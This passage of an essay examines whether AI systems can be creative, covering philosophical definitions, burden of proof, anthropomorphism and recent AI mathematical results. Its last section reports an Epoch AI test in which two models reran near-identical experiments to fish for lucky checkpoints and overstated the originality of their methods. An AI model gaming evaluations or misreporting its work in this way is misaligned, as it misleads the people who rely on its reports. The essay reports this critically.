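Guerzhoy (2026), in *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive*, also gives up on defining creativity by a list of conditions, at least for computers. On this view, creativity is a family resemblance concept, like "game", whose instances overlap in various ways without all sharing one feature. A program is creative if human judges say it is, and the judges need to consider how it works and what data it has already seen, not just one result.

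It may be very hard to turn these judgements into a formula. Guerzhoy compares creative programs to SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. Good solvers are intricate and do well on some kinds of problem but not others, and nobody has a full theory of what makes them good. If some solvers are creative, a theory of creativity would be at least as hard to find as a theory of good solvers. There is also no general method for telling whether two programs always behave alike, which makes it hard to extract a definition by comparing creative programs.

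Guerzhoy claims only that a definition *might* be elusive, so the argument doesn't rule out attempts like Yang and Tuzhilin's. It isn't a reason to drop the word either, since engineers can measure which solver is faster without a theory of why. But the argument explicitly bases creativity on people's experience of themselves and one another. On this account, a program's strange but successful method isn't creative if judges don't recognise it as creative.

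### Separating the product from the process

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi keep the word "creativity" but distinguish two meanings. "Functionalist" creativity means that a result is observably new, valuable and surprising. "Ontological" creativity concerns the process behind the result, the creator's character and motives, and the surrounding culture. They apply both meanings to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act over many steps.

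Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that agents have functionalist creativity, though not its highest form. Agents can combine ideas and explore a conceptual space, as when GPT-5.2 found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions. But the two deny that agents can yet transform a space, except perhaps where further training has pushed a model away from the human patterns it learned. That exception could be large, since developers also train models by rewarding correct answers, whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. Their conclusion also dates from April 2026, before some of the most important AI results in mathematics.

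Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that agents mostly lack ontological creativity. Agents can now check their own work and respond to their surroundings, which is an improvement on a language model alone. However, the two researchers say that agents have no interest in a task for its own sake, that experience does not permanently change the underlying model, and that agents have no intentions or personality. They link all three gaps to a lack of consciousness. The requirement for lasting learning seems too strict, because a composer who lost the ability to form new memories could still write an original tune.

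The split lets people who disagree about AI accept the same description of it. It also covers evolution, whose products can be creative in the functionalist sense without an agent. But the two kinds of creativity don't have equal status. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* says that intelligence may be enough to *do* something creative, but that *being* creative, at least on stricter definitions, also takes sentience. Someone told that an agent has only the functionalist kind can still ask whether it is really creative, which is the question Shevlin wanted to get rid of.

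### Law, prizes and credit

Patent law works fairly well without the word "creativity". Even in Thaler's cases, the argument was about the word "inventor". But patent tests can't replace the concept of creativity everywhere. As Chen points out, a mathematical method or an economic theory doesn't qualify for a US patent, however original it is. US copyright law does use the word. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a work needs at least a little creativity to be protected by copyright, and refused to protect an alphabetical telephone directory.

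A prize jury can choose the best novel or the most important proof without deciding whether its author was creative. Organisers who want only human entrants can say so in the rules. Everyday credit is harder to give without the word or something close to it. If a chemist calls a colleague's idea creative, she usually means that it was the colleague's own and that others might well have missed it. She could say "original" or "ingenious" instead, but people could then argue about whether a machine is original or ingenious.

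Researchers also have reasons to care how an answer came about. In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity*, Duede (2025) distinguishes creative approaches from creative products when considering how AI affects creativity within scientific disciplines. A mathematician might welcome a machine's proof and still regret that nobody in the field had the chance to work it out.

Shevlin's proposal applies only to science, because he expects the word "creativity" to remain useful in everyday life and in the philosophy of art. In *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) take a compatible position. They reject intentional agency as a general requirement for creativity but would keep it in some specific areas. An art prize could therefore require the artist to have meant something by the work, and biologists studying crows would not have to apply the same requirement.

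## Who has to prove what when a definition leaves machines or animals out

An art prize can exclude machines by saying so in its rules, but someone who says that machines can't be creative is making a claim about the world, and the claim may be wrong. When there is little evidence, the outcome of such an argument often depends on who has the burden of proof, the duty to supply evidence, because that side loses if nobody supplies any.

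In a criminal trial, the prosecution has the burden of proof. If it presents no evidence, the court acquits, but an acquittal doesn't establish that the defendant is innocent. Similarly, a lack of proof that crows are creative doesn't prove that they aren't. Perhaps nobody has looked, or the tests were too weak.

Suppose a researcher hides food under one of two cups and gives a crow a clue to which one. A crow that guesses will be right half the time. Researchers usually count a score as better than guessing only if a guessing crow would do at least that well less than 5% of the time. In a test of ten trials, that means at least nine right. A crow that understands the clue but is easily distracted, and so chooses correctly three times in four, has only about a 24% chance of passing, so failing is weak evidence that a crow doesn't understand. With 100 trials the pass mark is 59, and the same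 crow would almost certainly pass, so a crow that failed probably couldn't use the clue that well.

Someone who says "I'm not convinced yet" only needs to point out gaps in the evidence. Kelly and Runco go further and say that AI can't be creative, so they need to support that claim.

### The case for starting from doubt

In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, that we shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental capacity if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn to do this. Tony used to push his head between the railings to look out, happened to lift the latch one day, and over the following weeks stopped trying the wrong gaps. A visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

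The canon guards against anthropomorphism, which is crediting a non-human with human-like capacities on too little evidence. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans did well only when he could see someone who knew the answer. Questioners unknowingly relaxed a little when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping. This mistake is even more tempting with chatbots, because they write fluently about feelings.

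Statistics gives another reason to start from doubt. Researchers usually test a null hypothesis, in this case that the crow is guessing, because it makes an exact prediction. The hypothesis that the crow understands the clue doesn't predict exactly how often it will choose correctly. Also, one good experiment can show that a crow solved a new problem, but no number of failures can show that crows never do, so it makes sense to ask first for evidence that they can, which is easier to get.

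Even so, doubt about whether a machine or animal is creative isn't evidence that it isn't. A null hypothesis is a starting point for a calculation, and failing to reject it doesn't confirm it. Morgan's canon also depends on ranking mental capacities as higher or lower, and an explanation that relies on lower capacities isn't always simpler. If a crow solves twenty different problems, one general ability may explain this more simply than twenty separate habits that happen to work. Morgan later added that we may appeal to a higher capacity if we have independent evidence that the animal has it.

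### How doubt goes wrong

The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to see human-like traits in animals. When someone tickles a young chimpanzee, it makes a hoarse panting sound, which some scientists preferred to call "vocalised panting" rather than laughter. De Waal argued that this caution makes explanations more complicated, because chimpanzees and humans have a recent common ancestor. If they behave alike in similar situations, the simplest explanation is usually that the behaviour has similar causes.

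This argument is weaker for crows, because our last common ancestor with them lived over 300 million years ago. It doesn't apply to programs, which share no ancestor with us. A language model resembles us because it learned from our writing.

Researchers can also underrate an animal by giving it an unsuitable test. Gibbons once seemed less intelligent than other apes because they didn't pull in strings attached to food. But the strings lay flat on a surface, where gibbons have trouble picking things up because their long, hooked hands are suited to swinging from branches. When the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings to the gibbons' shoulder height in 1967, the animals solved the problem.

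Another mistake, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", is to compare non-humans with an idealised human. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, explain that it combines a human-centred definition of a mental capacity with an exaggerated idea of how well humans do. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, recalls that Seymour Papert gave a similar warning in the early days of AI about "the superhuman human fallacy". An example is saying that AI has failed because it can't write like Shakespeare, when hardly anyone can. Boden applies this to JAPE, a 1990s program that made up punning riddles, such as one that calls a murderer with fibre a cereal killer. Its riddles aren't very funny, but many riddles that people write aren't either.

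Millière and Rathkopf start by distinguishing performance, which is how well a system does on a particular task, from competence, which is its capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because they panic. They say that researchers who study language models readily consider that a good score might hide a lack of competence, but almost never that a bad score might hide competence.

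One of their examples concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where the reader has to match each verb to a distant subject. An earlier study had found that people did this better than language models. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

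The amount of computation can also matter. In another example, a model had to work out whether the jars or the glow sticks were too big when someone tried to fit glow sticks into jars. The model could process the sentence repeatedly before answering. It favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks" after more. Its training hadn't changed, so the first answer didn't show that the problem was beyond it.

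A model's supporters can explain away any failure like this. Researchers disagreed, for instance, about letter puzzles in which a model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way. Models did well with the ordinary alphabet but worse with a shuffled one. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also required counting, which models of the time did badly. Researchers can settle such a dispute by removing the suspected obstacle without giving away the answer. Raising the strings didn't teach the gibbons to pull them, so their success was good evidence that they could already solve the problem.

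Critics may dismiss a model's good performance because the model doesn't work as people do, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism". A program that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it would fail on a sum outside the table, but one with a general method can, even if no human uses that method. By this standard, a nonhuman method counts against a system only if it makes the system fail on new problems.

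So people make mistakes in both directions, and guarding against one doesn't protect us from the other. Millière and Rathkopf quote the philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", but sometimes we have to act before the evidence is complete.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

We can decide how much evidence to ask for by comparing the costs of the two mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a system has some capacity, *F* the cost of ascribing the capacity falsely, and *M* the cost of missing it. If we ascribe the capacity, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If we deny it, the expected cost is *pM*. Ascribing is therefore better when

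*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Courts do something similar. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. In a civil case the two mistakes are usually about equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5.

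Suppose that, based on the evidence, there is a 40% chance that an AI system is ingenious, meaning that it reliably finds a way to its goal when the known ways fail. The losses below are invented, but they show how the threshold changes with the decision.

| Decision | Cost of false ascription | Cost of missing it | Threshold | At *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to strengthen the security around it | 1 | 19 | 0.05 | Treat it as ingenious |
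| Whether to run a cheap pilot study | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | Treat it as ingenious |
| Whether to call it ingenious in a textbook | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | Don't |
| Whether to rely on it to improvise repairs in an emergency | 19 | 1 | 0.95 | Don't |

It is reasonable to buy a better lock in case the system is ingenious and still refuse to rely on its ingenuity when someone's life is at risk. The same thresholds apply to an animal if the consequences of being wrong are the same. A zookeeper choosing a lock for a crow's cage should also assume that the crow may be ingenious, because a stronger lock is cheap and an escaped crow is hard to catch. The kind of creature affects the probability that it is ingenious, since we know more about some species than others, and it may affect the consequences of being wrong. But it gives us no separate reason to raise the threshold.

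Instead of choosing between "ingenious" and "not ingenious", the textbook's author can write that nobody knows. Suppose that either mistake would do 10 units of harm and that leaving the question open would do 2, because readers learn less. She should then ascribe ingenuity if its probability is above 0.8, deny it if the probability is below 0.2, and otherwise leave the question open, as she would at 0.4.

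The rule helps only if we can roughly estimate the probability, which may be impossible for a condition such as consciousness. It also can't correct a definition that rules machines out from the start. If "creative" means "made by a human", the probability that a machine is creative is zero, whatever the consequences. Millière and Rathkopf similarly argue that if the definition of a capacity includes having a biological brain, a computer logically cannot have it, and experiments are irrelevant. We therefore need to ask whether a definition is fair before asking whether a system meets it.

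### Do people move the goalposts?

People often suspect that critics of AI add new requirements whenever machines meet the old ones. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for something like this in five studies with 5,111 participants. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI can also do, such as using logic or language, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a personality, being moral or feeling love. They checked this division by asking 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each.

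In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either a revolution in AI or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. Later studies tested other explanations, such as that people had guessed what the researchers wanted. The effect remained, and just mentioning that AI was improving was enough to produce it.

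But participants didn't lower their ratings of the attributes that humans share with AI, although Santoro and Monin had expected them to. People who read about AI considered logic as essential to being human as other participants did. They gave other attributes more importance without giving less to the shared ones, which is only part of what "moving the goalposts" usually means.

We also can't learn much about creativity from the studies, because it wasn't on the list. Participants rated what is essential to being human, and someone can think love is essential to humans without thinking creativity requires it. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading, so we don't know how long the change lasts. And even if news about AI leads a philosopher to propose a new requirement, the requirement may still be a good one. The studies are a reason to check when a requirement appeared, but not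 to reject it because it is recent.

### Four checks

We can ask four questions about any definition that leaves machines or animals out:

1. Did people state the requirement before a machine or animal seemed to meet the previous ones?
2. Do humans meet it when we test them in the same way?
3. Is there a reason for it apart from the exclusion?
4. Could any evidence show that a machine or animal meets it?

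A definition adopted after a difficult case appears can still be right. Astronomers adopted their current definition of a planet in 2006, after they discovered Eris, an object about the size of Pluto. The definition excluded Pluto because it shares its region of space with many similar objects, while the eight planets dominate theirs. Having no independent reason for a definition is a more serious fault than adopting it late. If no evidence could show that a machine meets a requirement, no experiment can show that it fails either, and the right conclusion is usually "we don't know".

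### Boden's "real" creativity

Boden defines creativity as coming up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, which a machine could do. But Boden treats whether a machine could *really* be creative as a separate question. *Creativity and AI* (2023) criticises Boden for holding that real creativity also involves autonomy, intentionality, valuation, emotion and consciousness, and argues that this two-part definition is implicitly anthropocentric.

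Boden's answer to whether computers could really be creative has varied. According to Bringsjord's review, Boden's book on the subject gives a guarded "yes" to whether computers could appear creative and a probable "no" to whether they could really be creative. In the magazine article *State of the art* (2000), Boden agreed with readers who think they can't, but said that this had nothing to do with the psychology of creativity. By 2009 Boden was calling the question "currently unanswerable", because it depends on unsolved problems about meaning and consciousness, and on whether we could ever accept a computer as part of the human moral community. A review in the New Art Examiner quotes Boden as "content to leave the question of 'real' computer creativity open".

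The extra conditions predate recent AI. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine wouldn't equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. No machine could write a decent sonnet at the time, so he didn't add the condition to exclude one that could.

People have all five characteristics on the list, but they don't obviously use all five every time they create something. A mathematician may feel nothing in particular while finding a proof, and songwriters say that tunes come to them from nowhere. If a person only has to be conscious and emotional in general, we can't require a machine to show that emotion went into each work.

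The independent reasons for the conditions vary in strength. There is a good reason to require valuation, because someone who can't tell a good idea from a bad one will succeed only by luck. There is also a good reason to require autonomy, since we don't usually credit people for carrying out someone else's instructions. Paul and Stokes's arguments for intentionality are weaker than they look. Emotion may help artists judge their work, but then the requirement is judgment, which a system might manage without emotion. Membership of the human moral community is the hardest condition to defend. It depends partly on whom we choose to accept, so a program could become creative just because people changed their minds about it, and a crow might never qualify.

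As with Gaut's flair, we can test valuation and some kinds of autonomy by watching what a system does, but there is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine. Boden's "unanswerable" is therefore a better conclusion than the earlier "probably not". It also makes the charge of anthropocentrism less serious, because leaving the question open doesn't exclude anyone. The charge is fairer against anyone who uses the same conditions to declare that machines aren't creative.

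Boden also describes people who excluded a machine whatever music it produced. Emmy, a program by the composer David Cope, wrote music in the style of Bach, Chopin and others. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought that such a program couldn't compose music of human quality, but changed his mind after playing some of its mazurkas. Many others dismissed the music because a computer had written it, and some refused to listen. Listeners who liked the music still tended to value it less because the program could produce endless amounts of it. In 2005 Cope destroyed the database that Emmy relied on, partly so that its output would be finite, like that of a human composer.

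### A proof that nobody has read

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that many mathematicians considered the most important open problem in their field. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the AI model Claude. He released it as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two organisations, including the one behind Lean, confirmed the proof the next day. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), the code has 17 million lines, and no human has read them all. Alpöge didn't release a version for people to read, which he said would have about 60,000 pages.

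De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that this shouldn't satisfy mathematicians. According to the magazine's summary of their article, they define a proof as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight, and the AI proofs haven't met that definition.

A much older definition, which Nesterov (2026) attributes to the mathematician David Hilbert in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the opposite result. Under it, a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, and nobody has to understand the list. Alpöge's code is much closer to this than almost anything in a mathematics journal, since mathematicians write in ordinary language and skip steps they expect readers to fill in. Nesterov doesn't know of any mathematician who has tried to publish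 proofs that strictly follow Hilbert's definition.

De Toffoli and Duede did not make up their demand to deny AI the credit. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check more cases than a person could check by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof has to be something a person can survey. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad, 2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who held that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly" about mathematics. *¿Una prueba matemática que sólo una máquina entiende es una prueba?* (Wicho, 2026) reports that mathematicians discussed how they would feel about an incomprehensible, computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis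 before one existed.

De Toffoli herself had already proposed a similar but less demanding definition. *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli 2021) defines a proof as a correct, "shareable" deductive argument from accepted premises, where "shareable" means that trained human minds could grasp it and see why it is supposed to be correct. Under this definition, several people can share a proof by each grasping a part of it, and they needn't gain any insight. Thurston was describing the aim of mathematics, not what counts as a proof. So making insight part of the definition seems to be new, although the demand for intelligibility is old.

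Some human work would also fail if a proof had to be intelligible throughout. It wouldn't be clear, for example, that Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem. In 1998 Thomas Hales offered a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the tightest way to stack equal spheres. De Toffoli recounts that twelve referees spent years on it and were still only 99% sure it was right. Mathematicians accepted it without reservation only after Hales and others had turned it into a formal proof that a computer could check. Anyone who says that Alpöge and Claude have no proof should say the same about Hales or explain the difference.

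We have good independent reasons to want proofs that people can understand. De Toffoli and Duede point out that a mathematician can in principle check an ordinary proof without trusting anyone else. A readable proof also contains ideas that others can use on new problems. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value for our knowledge.

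However, a reason to want understanding isn't necessarily a reason to refuse to call something a proof. An undated essay, *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, distinguishes two uses of a proof: to convince us that a claim is true and to help us understand why. The Lean code does the first very well, while readable arguments can do it badly. Alfred Kempe published a supposed proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody found the mistake for eleven years. Wicho quotes a joke by the astrophysicist Katie Mack that before the AI proof we were reasonably sure the hypothesis was true but didn't know why, and that now we are sure but still don't know why. The joke fairly describes what is missing, but the proof did give mathematicians the certainty they had wanted for more than 160 years.

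A machine could clearly meet De Toffoli and Duede's requirement, whereas it's unclear whether one could meet a requirement of consciousness. Claude or another system could write a shorter proof that people can follow, or mathematicians could work one out from the code. The requirement favours humans only as readers of proofs. De Toffoli illustrated this in 2021 with extraterrestrials so advanced that Fermat's Last Theorem, which took human mathematicians over 350 years to prove, was an easy step for them. They might know many theorems through reasoning they couldn't share with us, which wouldn't count as proof on De Toffoli's definition. But it would be odd to conclude that they were bad at mathematics, or that they had shown no ingenuity in finding the theorems.

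## Whether machine results are new or only rearranged human work

Mathematicians can accept a machine's proof and still doubt that the ideas in it are the machine's own. Ada Lovelace expressed this doubt in 1843 in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She thought it might one day compose elaborate music, but wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

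Alan Turing replied in 1950 to the objection that machines produce nothing new. If it meant that machines never surprise us, he thought it was false, because they often surprised him. But surprise is weak evidence of originality, since a bus timetable can surprise someone. Turing's better reply was to ask whether anyone could be certain that his own original work was not just "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the result of following well-known principles.

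### What recombination rules out

Under Lovelace's objection, the credit for a machine's results belongs to its programmer. This is harder to apply to language models, because nobody writes out the steps by which they solve a problem. Critics now tend to credit the people who wrote the training data instead. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together pieces of language according to how such pieces usually combine. On this view, whatever a model produces is rearranged human work.

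The charge that machines only rearrange human work is serious if the pieces are whole paragraphs or arguments, because pasting them together takes little invention. If the pieces are small enough, the charge applies to people too, since every English novel rearranges the same 26 letters and every formal proof applies fixed rules to statements that somebody already accepted. So a critic needs to specify how big the pieces are and show that the model can't work with smaller ones.

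Finding the right combination can also be the hard part. Suppose mathematicians know 1,000 techniques, and a proof needs five of them in the right order. There are 1,000⁵, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences, and a computer that tried a million every second would need about 32 years to try them all. Anyone who finds the right sequence in an afternoon must have had some sense of which ones were promising.

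People can learn from the world directly, whereas a model trained only on text learns about it from what people have written. This difference matters a lot in chemistry but less in mathematics. Many AI systems can now also run programs and learn from the results. Some systems have had no human examples to rearrange. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself.

A language model has also processed far more text than anyone could read. Boden's twelve-year-old gets credit for comparing sleep to knitting because she had never read *Macbeth*, but a language model has almost certainly processed the play many times. So an idea that is new to the model is usually one that nobody has published. In practice, this sets a higher standard for models than for people, who often get credit for reinventing something they hadn't come across.

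### The problem of grain

Whether something is new also depends on how finely we describe it. Shevlin illustrates this with a comedian and a jazz player. Suppose the comedian tells the same joke in Leeds and then in York. If we count jokes, the second performance contains nothing new, but if we count every pause and change of tone, it has never happened before. The jazz player may improvise a sequence of notes that nobody has played before, using phrases she plays every week, in a style that is decades old. Every act is new if we describe it finely enough, even a sneeze, but hardly any act is new if we describe it as coarsely as "making a noise".

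A description sorts acts into kinds, and an act is new under that description if no earlier act was of the same kind. If we divide those kinds into narrower ones, every act that was new stays new, and some that were old may become new. We can therefore roughly grade an act's novelty by finding the coarsest description under which it is still new. For example, a jazz solo played tonight may be new only as a sequence of notes, while the first jazz solo was also new as a style of music.

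The choice of description is still somewhat arbitrary, because the same solo may be new in its rhythm and old in its harmony. But we can at least use the same kind of description for people and machines. A critic who describes a painter's work by its brushstrokes and a program's by its genre will find the painter more original.

When judging ingenuity, it makes sense to count two methods as the same if someone who knew one could easily work out the other. A person who has pulled out a cork with a screw and pliers isn't being ingenious again when she pulls out another with a screw and a claw hammer.

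### A conjecture about dots

Mathematics is a good place to look for new ideas from machines, because mathematicians can check whether a result is correct and usually know whether anyone has proved it before. The answer to an open problem is new by definition, though it may rely on old ideas.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. The corners of a square with sides one unit long give four such pairs. If we squash the square until one of its diagonals is also one unit long, we get five. For large numbers of points, Erdős found that a grid gives many pairs. In a grid with a spacing of 1, a point three steps across and four steps up is exactly as far away as a point five steps across. If we take that distance as the unit, each point is one unit from other points in many directions. Erdős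 conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a grid.

By the end of May 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved this by finding arrangements better than Erdős's grid. Most mathematicians had assumed that Erdős was right and had looked for a proof, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026). The model combined discrete geometry with algebraic number theory, which OpenAI's researchers considered about as far apart as marathon running and pole vaulting. That exaggerates a little, because Erdős's grid already used some number theory, the fact that some numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. But nobody had used more advanced number theory to beat the grid.

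The mathematician Timothy Gowers said that if people had written the paper and sent it to *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended it without hesitation. Noga Alon said that AI had done what many excellent researchers had failed to do for years. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems and had criticised OpenAI's earlier claims about them, thought the model succeeded because it kept exploring directions people would have considered a waste of time. He also stressed that people had taken part throughout the research. Hulick (2026) reports in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result is correct but makes it harder to decide whom to credit for ideas.

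Persistence alone doesn't explain the result, though Bloom's explanation may make it sound that way. With so many possible directions, persistence helps only if some of the directions pursued are good.

### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns by the usual method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about *n*^2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Many researchers expected the best possible exponent to be 2.

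Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes two AI-generated proofs from OpenAI about the exponent of matrix multiplication. The first, released in October 2026, reduced the exponent to 9/4. The second, released in November, proved that no method can do better.

The October proof relied on a theory Strassen had developed, and people soon improved on the proof. Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and other mathematicians extended the result to every number system in which the question makes sense. Three of them also showed that this kind of argument could never get below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the result for other researchers.

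The origin of the November proof is harder to identify. It starts from the assumption that some method beats 9/4, then repeatedly uses that method to shrink networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually become smaller than another new theorem allows, so the method can't exist. Proof by contradiction is ancient, and the networks can use well-known ways of sorting a list. But Maier describes the argument for shrinking them, which takes up most of the paper's 111 pages, as new. He knew of no specialist who had publicly assessed its ideas by the end of November.

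### Two hypotheses about speed

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points. Researchers had made both methods slightly faster but had never reduced either exponent. The 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses were that nobody ever would. The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note from about two years earlier that calls both hypotheses widely believed. Its author believed them too, mainly because so many people had tried and failed to find faster methods.

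Both hypotheses turned out to be false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, reduce the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. This makes almost no practical difference, since *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% less than *n*² for a million numbers. But the result showed that a limit many researchers had relied on didn't exist.

An internal Anthropic research model, a version of Claude, discovered the main algorithm. An employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security depends on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, without human input during the session.

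The algorithm combines ideas that people had already worked out. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a search for triangles in a network, meaning three points all connected to one another. Matrix multiplication can count those triangles, but it also computes many entries of the answer that don't matter. Claude took a matrix method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 and left out the steps needed only for the unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified the algorithm, made it more powerful and found further uses for it.

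Whether this is new depends on the grain:

| Description of the algorithm | Had anyone done it before? |
|---|---|
| It uses matrix multiplication to find triangles | Yes, since the 1970s |
| It speeds up a matrix method by skipping unwanted entries | Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this with other methods and failed |
| It does this with Coppersmith's method from 1982 | Apparently not |
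| It beats the limits in the two hypotheses | No |

Vassilevska Williams had told students about the general approach years earlier, and one of them had written up some failed attempts by 2023. After seeing Claude's algorithm, Vassilevska Williams gave those unpublished notes to two publicly available Claude models, along with Coppersmith's paper and some related conjectures to refute. Both models refuted the conjectures within half an hour, and after one more prompt, both found a fast enough way to search for triangles. Without the notes, each model failed to refute them in all three attempts.

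This small, informal experiment suggests that the general approach was the hard part for the public models, and that people had thought of it first. The internal model, though, seems to have found it without the notes. If a student had taken her supervisor's failed idea and noticed that it works with a method from 1982, few people would say she had only rearranged Coppersmith's work.

The result also bears on Franceschelli and Musolesi's claim that AI agents can't yet transform a conceptual space. The two hypotheses worked rather like rules, because researchers used them to conclude that many other problems couldn't be solved much faster either. Now that the hypotheses have been disproved, Alman and Vassilevska Williams ask which ones should replace them. That is close to what Boden means by transformation, except that Claude showed a belief was false, while Schoenberg gave up a convention.

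In all three cases, the AI's result contradicted what most experts expected. A model that just repeated the most common opinion in its training data would have produced the answers that Erdős was right, that the exponent was probably 2, and that both hypotheses were true. So the simplest version of the parrot objection fails for these results. A more careful version is that the models built on human methods. This is clearly true of the October proof and the 3SUM algorithm, but it is also true of nearly all human mathematics.

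### A withheld invention

AI companies publicise their successes, and we rarely learn how many other problems the same models failed to solve. The research group Epoch AI avoided this bias by choosing a task in advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train AI models. People had recently invented one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper about it.

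Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, turn them into code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch then compared the improvement with the one that people had achieved. In simplified form, a model's share of the human gain is

(*m* − *b*) / (*h* − *b*)

where *b* is the score of the existing method, *h* is the score of the human invention, and *m* is the score of the model's invention. If the existing method scored 50 and the human invention 60, a model whose method scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

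Withholding an invention is a good way to test for novelty, because a model can't succeed by remembering the answer. We also know the task is possible, since people have done it. Epoch measured the improvement rather than similarity to the human method, so a model could have succeeded with a completely different idea.

GPT-5.6 Sol at first appeared to achieve 35% of the human gain, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for this. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. According to Owen and Bye, Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

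Both models also made their work look better than it was. They repeated almost identical experiments, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described some of these repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Both models' reports also overstated how original their methods were, although their reasoning showed that they had borrowed from existing work. We therefore shouldn't rely on a model's own account of its originality.

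The models reused old methods, as we would expect if they can only recombine what they know. But Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper during training, and they still didn't match its results. Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the human method without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. If models struggle with the method even when they know about it, the older models may have failed partly because they couldn't carry out ideas, not just because they didn't have them.

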